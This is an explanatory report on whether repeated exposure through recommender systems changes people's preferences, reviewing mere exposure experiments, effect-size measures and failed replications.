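# How strongly repeated algorithmic exposure can change human preferences

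## What counts as a preference change and how its size is measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or buy. Music services, online shops and social media feeds use them. One result is curated repetition, in which an algorithm repeatedly selects the same item or kind of item for one person. Some researchers fear that this repetition changes what people want as well as what they get. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) gives a reason this might happen, which is that a recommender predicts better if its users become more predictable. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have gathered evidence on the question, but they define "preference" differently and report their results on different scales.

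Suppose a music service adds an artist one listener has never heard before to that listener's queue several times a day for a month. By the end of the month, the listener is searching for the artist by name and pressing play, unprompted. The service's log records the plays but not the reasons for them. A play usually means at least thirty seconds of listening, which *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) describes as the industry's common threshold for paying out on a listen.

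### Four explanations

Familiarity may have raised the listener's liking. The mere exposure effect is increased liking for something after repeated encounters that bring no reward and no new information. (Real songs are a messy case, since each hearing can bring both.)

Choosing may have raised the listener's liking for the music. Over the month, the listener let some tracks play, skipped others and saved a couple to a playlist. Choice-induced preference change is a rise in liking for a chosen option, or a fall for a rejected one, caused by the act of choosing.

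Or the listener would have liked this artist all along but had never heard the music. Economists call this preference discovery, which means learning from experience what one already likes rather than developing a new preference. *Preference Discovery* gives the example of one of its co-authors, who had never eaten celeriac and expected not to like it, but liked it when she tried it.

The last possibility is that the service changed which artists are easy to find. After a month of plays, the artist appears on the home screen and at the top of the search suggestions, while other artists the listener would enjoy just as much take more effort to find. People can play more of whatever is easiest to find without preferring it any more than before.

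Discovery needs a closer look, because it can imitate a change of taste almost perfectly. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, give it a mathematical form. Their consumer has a fixed true value for each good, collected in a list β, but does not know β and acts on an estimate of it, β̂. Each experience yields utility

u = α + x′β + ε

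where x records what was in the bundle of goods, α is a known baseline and ε is random noise. The consumer fits β̂ to all past experiences, much as a statistician fits a regression line. β never moves. Choices do, because they follow β̂.

Estimates can also move in the wrong direction. If the service always plays the new artist alongside songs that turn out better than the listener expected, the listener cannot tell which part of the bundle made it better than expected. They may attribute some of the difference to the artist, so β̂ for the artist can rise even when it is already above β. In the model, consumers learn most from hearing each good alone. A provider who knows the consumer's errors can instead build bundles that produce no surprise on average, so that the consumer keeps buying and learns nothing. The provider can thus steer a listener's behaviour, perhaps for years, without changing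 their tastes.

### A test that would separate them

Ordinary listening logs can't establish whether a listener's preferences have changed. The service recommended an artist because it predicted the listener would like them, so later enthusiasm may only show that the prediction was good. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* points out that this problem is worse when the algorithm keeps learning. A better fit between listener and playlist could mean that the software now predicts the listener more accurately, that the listener's tastes have changed, or that the software has trained the listener into habits that score well on its objective.

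A researcher would have to control the exposure. They would recruit several thousand people who have never heard an artist and randomly assign them to hear that artist 0, 3, 10 or 30 times in a month, with other artists new to them filling the remaining slots. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the group with no plays shows how tastes would have drifted anyway. That is the right baseline. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) likewise proposes judging a shift against how preferences would have changed without the recommender. The groups in between give the dose curve, which is the relation between the number of exposures and the size of the change. The researcher would also randomly assign whose skip and save buttons work, while keeping the number of plays equal.

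Then, without the algorithm, everyone chooses something to hear from the same plain page. The page lists the artist and a dozen comparable ones in random order, with equal information about each. Two months later, with no recommendations of the artist in between, everyone gets the page again.

| Explanation | Result on the plain page | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity raised liking | Exposed listeners pick the artist more often | The gap grows with the number of plays, with or without working buttons |
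| Choosing raised liking | Exposed listeners pick the artist more often | The gap is larger where the buttons worked |
| Discovery of an existing taste | Some exposed listeners seek the artist out, others avoid the artist | A few attentive plays do most of the work, and the result lasts |
| Change in what was within reach | No gap | The gap returns in the ordinary app, where the artist is still prominent |

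Even this experiment would not fully separate discovery from familiarity. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, experiences are noisy, so a consumer may keep learning over many plays, and the dose curve for discovery could then look like the one for familiarity. The effects of discovery also may not average out to zero across listeners. People who overrate something tend to try it and correct themselves, while people who underrate it may never try it, which is why *Preference discovery* (2019) predicts that pessimistic errors will outlast optimistic ones. Making people listen to artists they had passed over could therefore raise average ratings without changing anyone's taste.

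Exposure can also continue during the follow-up. A listener who saved the songs in week two will probably still be playing them in week six, after the researcher has stopped presenting them.

### Preference and its neighbours

A preference here means a person's comparative evaluation of options, shown in ratings or in choices when the options and the information are held fixed. Philosophers use the word similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y". Holding options and information fixed excludes four things that are often mistaken for preferences.

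A preference can change because a belief about matters of fact has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they think fluoride prevents cavities, and who may stop preferring it if they stop believing this. Their desire for healthy teeth stays the same. Similarly, a feed that persuades a user that a brand is safer has changed a belief, and the user's choices follow from that belief.

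An attitude is a standing favourable or unfavourable view of one thing, without comparison to others, so a change in attitude ratings does not always mean a change in preference. If a month of heavy listening leads someone to rate every artist one point higher, their attitudes have all improved but their ranking of the artists is unchanged.

A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers with little evaluation, such as opening the same playlist on every commute. Habits can become preferences, and economists have built models of preference change around habit formation. But a person can also keep a habit while rating an alternative higher.

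Consumption is what a person plays, buys or reads, and it depends on price, placement and time as well as on liking. Companies that run recommenders mostly infer preferences from consumption, which causes much of the confusion in this area. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the industry has widely abandoned systems that draw on users' own ratings because they predict behaviour less well. A company can therefore report that its users' preferences have changed when it has only observed a change in their clicks.

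Stigler and Becker (1977) argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that repeated exposure can lead people to consume more of something without changing their tastes. They were responding to the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. In their account, people want "music appreciation", which they produce from listening time and skill, rather than music itself. Past listening builds the skill, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital, so each further hour yields more appreciation. The effective price of appreciation therefore falls, and people consume more of it with the same underlying tastes.

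No rating or choice could refute this thesis, and Stigler and Becker say it does not permit direct proof. They defend it as the more productive way to do economics, but it is less helpful for studying what algorithms do to people. In this report, a listener who used to rank the artist tenth and now ranks the artist first, with the same options and the same facts, has changed a preference, whatever the mechanism. Stigler and Becker do usefully warn that practice can alter what a person gets out of an option. A stricter theorist would want to separate that from a change in basic wants, which most experiments cannot do.

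### Reading the sizes

Suppose exposed listeners in the experiment rate the artist 0.8 points higher on a nine-point scale. Whether that is a lot depends on how much ratings vary from person to person. The standard deviation (SD) measures this spread and is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. Dividing the difference between conditions by the SD of the outcome gives a standardized effect, written as d or in "SD units". If the SD is 2 points, d = 0.8/2 = 0.40.

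Other studies report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two things vary together. An r of 0 means no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one that goes with the other, so r = 0.26 corresponds to about 7%. For two groups of equal size the conversion is

d = 2r/√(1 − r²)

and r = 0.26 becomes 0.52/0.966, or a d of about 0.54.

d is easier to picture when converted into the probability that a randomly chosen exposed person scores higher than a randomly chosen unexposed person. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, this probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. The probability is 50% when there is no effect, about 53% when d is 0.12, 61% when d is 0.40, and 65% when d is 0.54.

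Studies usually report yes-or-no outcomes in percentage points. If 10% of unexposed listeners pick the artist and 12% of exposed listeners do, the effect is 2 percentage points, or a 20% relative increase. The standard deviation (SD) of a yes-or-no outcome is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes. At 10% the SD is 0.30, so a 2-point effect is about 0.07 SD. At 50% the SD is 0.50, so the same effect is 0.04 SD.

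Many papers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013) warns in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that these labels, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed, are arbitrary. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* gives lower benchmarks of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65, based on the effects that social psychologists report. An effect with a small d can still matter, and Lakens gives the example of an intervention that reliably lowers suicide rates with a d of 0.1.

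A more serious trap is that two studies can both report "d" and mean different quantities. Lakens shows this with invented ratings of two films, averaging 8.7 and 7.7 out of 10. If twenty people each rated one film, d is 1.13, and a random rating of the better film beats a random rating of the other 79% of the time. If ten people rated both films, the same numbers can give a d of 1.50 and a figure of 93%. The ratings have not changed. The second calculation divides by the spread of each person's own difference score, which is small here because people who liked one film tended to like the other. (The formula with √2 does not apply to this version of d.)

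Laboratory studies of exposure often compare each person's responses with their own, using neutral stimuli such as unfamiliar shapes, about which nobody has an opinion yet. Studies of feeds and politics mostly compare different people on attitudes they have held for years. A half-point shift gives d = 0.50 when the SD is 1 point, but only 0.20 when the SD is 2.5. Settled attitudes are also probably harder to shift by half a point. A d of 0.5 from the laboratory therefore does not predict the effect on a live platform, and ranking studies by d alone can mislead badly.

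Retention is the share of an initial change that remains after a given delay, which must be reported with the figure. If the gap between exposed and unexposed listeners is 0.40 SD on the last day of the month and 0.10 SD eight weeks later, retention at eight weeks is 25%. Retention estimates are unreliable when the initial change is small, because the ratio of two uncertain numbers can vary widely when the denominator is close to zero.

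### Weighing a body of studies

Every effect size is an estimate, and it is less precise when the sample is small. For the film example with twenty raters, the 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 0.16 to 2.06. A meta-analysis addresses this by averaging the results of many studies of the same question, usually giving more weight to more precise studies.

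Publication bias, which arises when journals and researchers leave small or null results unpublished, makes the average published effect too large. Selective reporting within a study, such as measuring five outcomes and writing up only the one that worked, also inflates the average. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* cites one large replication project in which the mean effect fell from r = 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications, and another in which the median fell from d = 0.60 to 0.15. Statistical corrections exist, but *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude* reports that they lowered estimates only a little on average across 433 psychological meta-analyses, so a corrected average may still be too high.

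Preregistration addresses the problem earlier by having researchers file their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before they see the data. Readers can then check whether the reported result is the one the researchers set out to test. When a large preregistered replication contradicts an old meta-analysis, the replication is usually more reliable on the particular effect it tested.

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. A Bayes factor helps to tell these apart by comparing how probable the data are under two hypotheses. BF₁₀ = 5 means that the data are five times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none, so a reader who began with even odds should now favor an effect by five to one. BF₀₁ is the inverse ratio, so BF₀₁ = 5 is equally strong evidence for no effect. A value near 1 means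 that the data barely favor either hypothesis. The Bayes factor depends partly on how large an effect the researcher assumed under the hypothesis that there is one. Data that are strong evidence against a d of 0.5 may be very weak evidence against a d of 0.05.

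## How much repeated exposure raises liking in laboratory experiments

Laboratory experiments provide far more evidence about familiarity than a music service's logs could. Psychologists mostly use material that nobody could already have a taste for, such as invented words or characters from a script the participants can't read. This largely rules out preference discovery, since there is very little to discover in a nonsense word. It also makes the material unlike most of what people encounter in a feed.

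*Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) set the pattern for later experiments, but it began with correlations. Zajonc gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "add" and "subtract", and asked which word in each pair meant the more desirable thing. In 126 pairs, the preferred word was also the more common one in print. Other students' liking for ten vegetables closely followed how often the vegetables' names appeared in print. Zajonc recognized that people may like roses because they see so many, or growers may plant so many because people like them. To test whether exposure causes liking, he had to control the exposures himself.

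### The standard procedure

Zajonc's first experiment used twelve seven-letter nonsense words and 72 participants, and later researchers have mostly kept its outline.

1. The experimenter gives a cover story. Here it was that the study concerned the pronunciation of foreign words.
2. Participants see some items more often than others. Two words came up once, two came up twice, and further pairs came up 5, 10 and 25 times, which made 86 cards in random order. Each card stayed up for about two seconds while the experimenter said the word and the participant repeated it. Two words never appeared.
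3. Participants rate everything, including the items they never saw. Zajonc told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, from 0 (bad) to 6 (good), what each one meant.
4. Across participants, every item takes a turn at every frequency. A word that simply sounds pleasant then can't produce the result.

A second experiment replaced the words with Chinese-like characters, which participants only looked at. A third used yearbook photographs of men, and participants rated how much they might like each man. The last column of the table shows how many items scored higher after 5, 10 or 25 showings than after 0, 1 or 2.

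| Material | Mean rating, never shown | Mean rating, 25 showings | Items that followed the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

So 25 showings moved ratings by about a point on a seven-point scale, from just below neutral to just above it. Nobody came to love a nonsense word. And only the photographs tested liking directly. In the other two experiments, participants were guessing what a word meant, which is closer to a belief than to a preference, though later studies that ask about liking often get similar results. (Experiments with faces have sometimes found nothing.)

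Most of the increase in liking came from the early showings. Zajonc plotted the ratings against the logarithm of the number of showings and got roughly straight lines, so each doubling of the showings added about the same amount. If ratings of the characters had exactly followed the logarithm of n + 1, where n is the number of showings, the first five showings would have produced 55% of the total gain and the last fifteen 26%. A second gain of the same size would have taken another 650 showings.

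Zajonc used the same curve to explain why two other researchers found no change in how people rated ordinary English words after repeating them up to ten times. Ten more encounters barely increase the total exposure of someone who has already met a word a thousand times. If that is right, a recommender could raise a listener's liking for an unknown artist with a few plays, but could do almost nothing to raise it for an artist they have heard for years.

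### Pooled results and the shape of the dose curve

*Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989) pooled 208 experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's monograph and found an average correlation between exposure and liking of r = 0.26, or a d of about 0.54. The experiments predate preregistration, so this average is probably somewhat too high.

The effect also varied a lot around the average. Bornstein found larger effects when the items were complex, when each one appeared briefly, when they were repeated fairly few times, and when participants rated them after a delay. The effect was moderate when a session mixed many items and not significant when participants saw a single item over and over. Gains often levelled off after about ten exposures.

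Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, looked at the shape of the dose curve. From 81 articles they took 268 estimates of how ratings changed with the number of exposures. On average the curve had a positive slope and a negative quadratic term, so liking rose, flattened and eventually fell. Such a curve has the form

L(n) = b0 + b1·n − b2·n²

where L is liking, n is the number of exposures, b0 is liking before any exposure, and b1 and b2 are positive. One more exposure adds roughly b1 − 2·b2·n. This reaches zero, and liking peaks, at

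n* = b1/(2·b2)

In an invented example, liking on a seven-point scale changes by b1n − b2n² after n exposures, with b1 = 0.03 and b2 = 0.00025. Liking peaks after 60 exposures (0.03/0.0005), at 0.9 points above its starting value. The first 30 exposures produce three quarters of that gain (0.675 points). By 120 exposures liking is back at its starting value, and further exposures push it lower.

The turning point is much less certain than the formula makes it look. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, cite the 2017 meta-analysis for a peak at approximately 60 exposures in experiments like theirs, and add that the peak probably depends on the design and the items. That need not conflict with Bornstein's levelling-off at about ten exposures, because a parabola is very flat near its top. In the invented example, anything from 40 to 80 exposures gives a gain within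 0.1 points of the maximum. A parabola also falls as steeply as it rises, so if liking actually rises quickly and falls slowly, fitting a parabola can put the peak in the wrong place.

Results vary widely between experiments. In a 1972 experiment by Zajonc and colleagues, liking for reproductions of artworks rose up to five exposures and then fell steadily. When they repeated it with photographs of men and with nonsense syllables, liking did not fall. In other experiments from his group, liking did not decline even after more than 80 exposures.

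Montoya and colleagues found the rise and fall in liking for all types of visual material but not for sounds. They found it for exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute. This odd pattern may partly reflect the kinds of material researchers tend to use for each duration. They also found it both when sessions mixed items and when they didn't, which is hard to reconcile with Bornstein's null result for single items.

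### Background music and attentive listening

It is surprising that liking for sounds did not eventually fall with repetition, since most people have grown sick of a song. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004) suggest a likely reason in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*. They propose that the effect of repetition on liking depends on whether people are paying attention.

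Their clearest experiment used 15-second excerpts from orchestral recordings. Forty undergraduates heard six excerpts, two of them twice, two eight times and two 32 times. Half of the students listened closely, because they had to name the lead instrument each time. The other half heard the same music quietly in the left ear while a narrator read a Stephen King story in the right, and they had to press buttons whenever the narrator said "the" or "and". Everyone then rated the excerpts, along with some new ones, from 1 to 7.

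Among the attentive listeners, mean liking rose to 4.65 after 8 hearings, but after 32 it had fallen back to the level for music they had never heard. Among the distracted listeners, liking rose at every step through 32 hearings.

The other two experiments used short, mechanical sequences of notes and up to 64 hearings. Among distracted listeners, liking again rose with the number of hearings. Among attentive listeners who had to count the notes in plain piano sequences, liking did not change, with every mean between 3.72 and 3.85. When six instruments played the sequences and attentive listeners had to name the instrument, liking rose slightly to a peak at four hearings, then fell slightly.

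Richer music therefore produced both the larger gain in liking and the larger drop. Szpunar and colleagues suggest that listeners enjoy a piece more as they learn its structure, then get bored once nothing is left to learn. Later work on unfamiliar melodies is consistent with the learning part of this explanation. According to PsyPost's *Psychological and neurobiological foundations of musical pleasure illuminated by new research*, violations of listeners' expectations affected liking more after more exposure, and Chinese and American listeners responded similarly. If learning drives the gain, though, the gain isn't an effect of *mere* exposure, because each hearing gave listeners new information.

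The distracted condition is probably more relevant to a music service, since Szpunar and colleagues note that most everyday listening is incidental. An algorithm that keeps adding an artist to a work playlist may therefore be able to continue for longer before listeners get bored than one that repeats the same song to an attentive listener. But each experiment lasted 40 minutes or less, with 20 to 30 people per condition, and the results don't rule out that liking would eventually fall among distracted listeners too. Each unattended hearing may have a smaller effect, so that these listeners were still on the early part of the same curve.

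### Why repetition might raise liking

Zajonc's own explanation was that animals and people are somewhat uneasy around new things, which might be dangerous, and that each harmless encounter reduces this unease. He cited a description of young ravens that fly up to a perch and stare at an unfamiliar bottle for hours before going near it.

He also measured the skin conductance (a sign of arousal) of people reading nonsense words. Conductance rose sharply at a new word, but the rise shrank with repeated showings and levelled off after seven or eight. A word that first appeared late in the session still produced a large rise, so participants had not simply tired of the task.

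Wariness alone can't explain why liking would fall, so the two-factor model, developed by the psychologists Daniel Berlyne and David Stang, adds boredom. Liking rises while the loss of wariness outweighs boredom and falls afterwards, and it should rise and fall faster for simple items than for complex ones. The music results partly fit the model, since attentive listeners' liking peaked at four hearings for the note sequences and at eight for the orchestral excerpts. Their liking for the piano sequences didn't change, which is harder to explain with the model.

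Processing fluency is how easily a person takes something in. Repetition makes an item easier to process, and in the simplest version of the theory, people like that ease. In a more elaborate version, people notice the ease and mistake it for liking, unless they realise that it comes from having seen the item before. This version predicts weaker effects when people remember the exposures. It also predicts that the same ease will raise ratings of whatever quality the experimenter asks about. Szpunar and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which familiar shapes seemed brighter to people judging brightness and darker to people judging darkness.

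If the misattribution explanation is right, some of the rise in ratings comes from people mistaking the source of a feeling, and it might vanish once someone pointed out the real source. A higher rating would then be weak evidence that the person wants the thing more.

In six experiments, Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, found that repeated exposure raised liking more when participants mentally rehearsed the letters, non-words or abstract images as they saw them. The usual explanation, which combines fluency and misattribution, doesn't account for this difference.

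Salience is the extent to which an item stands out from its surroundings. Mrkva and Van Boven argue that items shown often stand out and that people like what stands out. Unlike the other mechanisms, salience is relative by definition, so the theory predicts that an item's *share* of the showings will matter more than the number of times it is shown. It also predicts that items shown often will provoke stronger feelings and more extreme ratings. If people already dislike an item, more extreme ratings would be more negative, which should roughly cancel out the increase in liking.

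### Testing shares against counts

Mrkva and Van Boven first gathered ratings from older experiments for Chinese characters that participants had seen exactly nine times. The scale ran from −3 (dislike) to 3 (like). These characters averaged 0.77 when the other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when the others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when the others appeared 243 times.

They warn against relying on this comparison because the numbers come from different experiments and articles, they had to estimate some means from published graphs, and the differences may have causes other than relative exposure. Tedium is an obvious candidate, since participants who saw one character 243 times may have been too bored to like any of the characters.

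So they ran five experiments of their own with American adults recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks. The first four varied the number of one-second showings in a slideshow, and the fifth kept the number of showings equal and varied how much an item stood out. The items were mainly Chinese characters and Turkish words, with pieces of an abstract painting in the first three experiments and English words in the fourth. The last column gives d, the difference between the first and last means in the row divided by the SD of the ratings.

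| Experiment | People | What varied | Mean liking (−3 to 3) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9, 3 or 0 showings in one slideshow | 0.30, 0.05, −0.28 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 105 | 9, 3, 1 or 0 showings, with a search task added | 0.18, 0.11, 0.10, 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 3, mixed slideshow | about 100 | 9, 3 or 1 showings in one slideshow | 0.48, 0.21, −0.04 | 0.39 |
| 3, uniform slideshows | about 300 | 9, 3 or 1 showings, the same for every item a person saw | 0.58, 0.51, 0.36 | 0.16 |
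| 4 | 192 | Most, middle or least frequent item in the slideshow | 0.22, 0.19, 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 180 | Item that stood out or item that blended in, with equal showings | 0.51, 0.15 | 0.22 |

Experiment 1 reproduced the classic exposure effect, though it was somewhat smaller than Bornstein's average. Experiment 2 found only small differences, well within chance. Its participants also had to press a key whenever one randomly chosen item appeared, and they liked that item much better than the rest (0.69 against 0.04). Mrkva and Van Boven interpret this as an effect of salience, but acknowledge that finding a target may simply feel rewarding. They suggest that the search may have masked the exposure effect, or that the null result was ordinary variation between experiments.

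The third experiment separated the effect of an item's share of the showings from the effect of its absolute count. Some participants saw a slideshow that mixed frequent and rare items. Others saw slideshows of only two items, both shown equally often. Going from one showing to nine raised liking by 0.52 points in the mixed slideshow and by 0.22 points across the uniform ones. Both increases were statistically significant, and so was the difference between them. Zajonc had held that liking depends on the absolute count and that the two designs should work equally well.

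In Mrkva and Van Boven's Experiment 4, one group saw items 9, 3 and 1 times, while another saw them 27, 18 and 9 times. Items shown nine times were thus the most frequent in one group and the least frequent in the other. Relative exposure raised liking, but the effect was tiny, with a d of about 0.10. Absolute exposure had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for relative exposure. However, because the two rise together within each slideshow, the analysis could separate them only by comparing two groups of roughly 100 people, so it could easily have missed a modest absolute effect. Mrkva and Van Boven say that the null result does not mean the effect is zero, and their third experiment did find an absolute effect.

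In the fourth experiment, participants also learned whether each word had a good or bad meaning, and repetition raised liking mainly for the good words. Liking for those rose from 0.67 for the least frequent to 0.96 for the most frequent, while liking for the bad words rose only from −0.60 to −0.57.

In the fifth experiment, nine items appeared on screen together for equal time, and one was a different shade of grey from the others. Standing out raised liking by 0.38 points in the statistical model. But Mrkva and Van Boven also varied how easily people could read the items against the background, and greater readability raised liking by about as much, 0.39 points.

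In the earlier experiments, people's ratings of how much each item stood out accounted for more of the exposure effect than their ratings of how easy it was to process. That evidence is weaker, since the same people answered all the questions on similar scales. Judgments of ease are also partly relative, so fluency can also explain why an item's share of exposures matters. The experiments give the least support to the idea that exposure increases liking by reducing wariness. In the first experiment, people rated even items they had never seen at only 2 on a five-point scale of unease, and in the second and fourth, exposure did not significantly change their unease. Salience and fluency probably both contribute, but these experiments don't show how much each does.

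### Shares of attention in a feed

If shares matter more than counts, the time someone spends on a feed is a poor guide to how much mere exposure will change their liking. A hypothetical listener hears 60 tracks a day, nine of them by one artist. In one version of the service, the other 51 plays go to 51 different artists, and in another they go to just two. A theory based on counts predicts the same liking in both versions, because the count is nine in each. The salience theory predicts more liking in the first version, where every other artist is played only once. If the listener doubles their listening time and the mix stays the same, counts double but shares don't change, so the salience theory predicts little change in liking.

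A recommender system sets these shares directly, since ranking one item higher moves others down. In the third experiment, items shown nine times scored about the same in the mixed slideshow (0.48) as in the uniform one (0.58), but items shown once scored much lower in the mixed slideshow (−0.04) than in the uniform one (0.36). The gap between frequent and rare items was wider in the mixed slideshow mostly because the rare items were rated lower. If this carries over to feeds, concentrating on a few artists may do less to increase liking for them than to make the neglected artists look worse by comparison. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison is between separate groups and the mixed slideshow contained more items.

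An experimenter who compares promoted items with buried ones on the same platform will overstate the effect of promotion alone, because some of the gap comes from the harm of being buried.

Repeated exposure should raise liking less outside the laboratory. Mrkva and Van Boven chose dull, similar items so that small differences would be visible. They expect exposure to matter less to people with expertise or settled preferences. They also expect it to matter less where good and bad items appear side by side, because the differences in quality could outweigh its effect. Most feeds mix good and bad items in this way.

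Feeds also tend to show similar items, such as songs in the same style or videos on the same subject, and seldom repeat the identical item 25 times. Zajonc wrote that his experiments had left open whether liking spreads to similar items. He and his colleagues later argued that it does, but they based this on images shown too briefly for people to notice consciously.

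## Failed replications, limiting conditions and duration of the mere exposure effect

In 2022 a group of psychologists hoped to use the mere exposure effect in care homes. If repetition makes faces more likable, new residents might settle in faster after seeing many photographs of the staff and other residents. The psychologists first tested whether the effect works in older adults, but found it in neither the older adults nor the younger adults recruited for comparison.

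### Four experiments with neutral faces

Chow, Rhodes and colleagues describe four online experiments in *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*. For each, they recruited 50 people aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged 65 or over, and analysed data from 92 to 96 of them after exclusions.

Participants first saw 24 photographs of neutral faces and pressed a key to say whether each showed a man or a woman. This task kept them looking at the faces without drawing their attention to whether they liked them. In the first three experiments, each face appeared three, five or seven times. Each appearance lasted a tenth of a second in the first experiment, half a second in the second and one second in the third. The fourth experiment used a new set of faces and showed each one once or three times. After a five-to-ten-minute questionnaire, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would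 like the person in each of the 24 photographs and in 24 new ones.

Repetition made no detectable difference, with Bayes factors of 79, 48, 33 and 16 against an effect. When Chow and colleagues analysed the age groups separately, seven of the eight comparisons still gave Bayes factors of at least 6 against an effect. The exception was the younger group in the third experiment, where the Bayes factor of 1.8 was inconclusive.

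Participants rated younger faces about a quarter of a point higher than older ones, as in earlier research, so they weren't pressing keys at random. The result also didn't change when Chow and colleagues excluded everyone who had often misjudged whether a face was male or female.

Chow and colleagues did not preregister the study, but this matters less than it would for a positive finding because they wanted the effect for their care-home plan. They also published their data and code.

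One of their explanations is that people may be reluctant to call one stranger more likable than another from a photograph, so they give similar ratings, which would hide any effect. Young (2022), in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, points out that people probably feel no such reluctance about a song or a picture. The reluctance can't have been total, though, since participants did favour the younger faces.

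Another is the decline effect, the tendency of some published effects to shrink or vanish as researchers test larger and more varied groups of people. Chow and colleagues list other recent failures, including one of the five experiments by Mrkva and Van Boven. They also wonder whether the mere exposure effect has become so well known that it no longer works on younger adults, which nobody has measured. The term "decline" mostly describes a pattern, which small early samples and unpublished null results would produce even if the true effect had never changed.

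### Larger samples and smaller effects

Much larger experiments do find an effect, but a very small one. In *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues recruited 3,623 visitors to a research website for three studies and analysed data from 2,896 of them. In the first two studies, people saw two nonsense words, one more often than the other. The largest difference was twelve showings to one. In the third, which they preregistered, everyone saw one invented food brand twelve times and another twice, and never saw a third. Each showing lasted a second.

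Participants rated the items from 1 to 9, and they also completed implicit measures, which infer liking from indirect responses. Van Dessel and colleagues used three:

- In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words with two keys. If they are faster when the frequent nonsense word shares a key with pleasant words, the test counts this as liking.
- In the Affect Misattribution Procedure, a brand flashes up just before an unfamiliar Chinese character, and people judge how pleasant the character is. Liking for the brand should spill over into the judgment.
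- In evaluative priming, a nonsense word flashes up before a good or bad word, which people must classify quickly. A liked nonsense word should speed up responses to good words.

The first test gave effects of 0.15 and 0.18, and the second gave 0.06, or about one percentage point more "pleasant" answers. Priming showed nothing, with a Bayes factor of 21 against an effect, though Van Dessel and colleagues note that it is the least reliable of the three. (These are within-person figures, based on each person's own difference score.)

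When asked how much they liked the words, people rated the more frequent word 0.13 points higher than the other, an effect size of 0.07. They rated the more frequent brand 0.09 points higher on average, an effect size of 0.05. If people's difference scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.07 means that about 53% of people lean towards the more frequent item.

For the brands, Van Dessel and colleagues treated each person's three comparisons (twelve showings against none, two against none, twelve against two) as separate observations. Any two of them determine the third, so the evidence is weaker than their statistics imply. Using a single comparison avoids this problem. Among people who correctly remembered which brand had appeared more often, the brand they saw twelve times scored 0.15 points higher than the one they never saw, an effect size of 0.08.

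The implicit results are some evidence that the liking is real. If people mistook ease of processing for liking only when asked for a rating, exposure shouldn't affect a sorting task they do beforehand, but it did. The result isn't decisive, because sorting can also depend on how much an item stands out, and repetition makes items stand out.

These small positive results and Chow's null results are compatible. A study needs about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a within-person effect of 0.07. With 95 people, the smallest effect it would have that chance of detecting is about 0.29. Chow's design was somewhat more sensitive than this comparison implies, because participants rated eight faces at each number of repetitions, which averages out some of their chance likes and dislikes. Still, the four experiments are strong evidence against a moderate effect on faces and weak evidence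 against a tiny one.

*Exposure Is Not Enough* (de Zilva, Vu and colleagues, 2013) provides another large sample. It tested whether exposure works without awareness, but the items participants could see amount to an ordinary exposure experiment. The published d values use a formula that doubles the within-person figure, so the table halves them.

| Study | People analysed | Items | Most showings | Within-person effect on rated liking |
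|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, four experiments | 92 to 96 each | Neutral faces | 7 | None detected |
| Van Dessel and colleagues, 1 and 2 | 1,940 | Nonsense words | 12 | 0.07 |
| Van Dessel and colleagues, 3 | 956 | Invented brands | 12 | 0.05 |
| de Zilva and colleagues, 1, visible items | 842 | Meaningless outlines | 20 | 0.08 |
| de Zilva and colleagues, 2, visible items | 188 | Faces | 20 | 0.43 |

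The last row is hard to reconcile with the first. The effect may require more than seven showings for faces. The difference may also arise because de Zilva's students rated how pleasant a face was, not whether they would like the person. Results were also mixed in *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference*. People who had just meditated preferred neutral faces they had seen before, by 0.32 points in one group and 0.38 in another, but the control group rated familiar and new faces almost identically (4.27 and 4.30).

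Small studies help explain why published effects look stronger than those found in large samples. In *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect*, 24 people preferred advertising images they had already seen, with a within-person effect of 0.48. With 24 people, an effect must reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size can report either a fairly large effect or none. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, also with 24 people, reported none for painted portraits. Publication bias can greatly inflate the average effect across studies this small.

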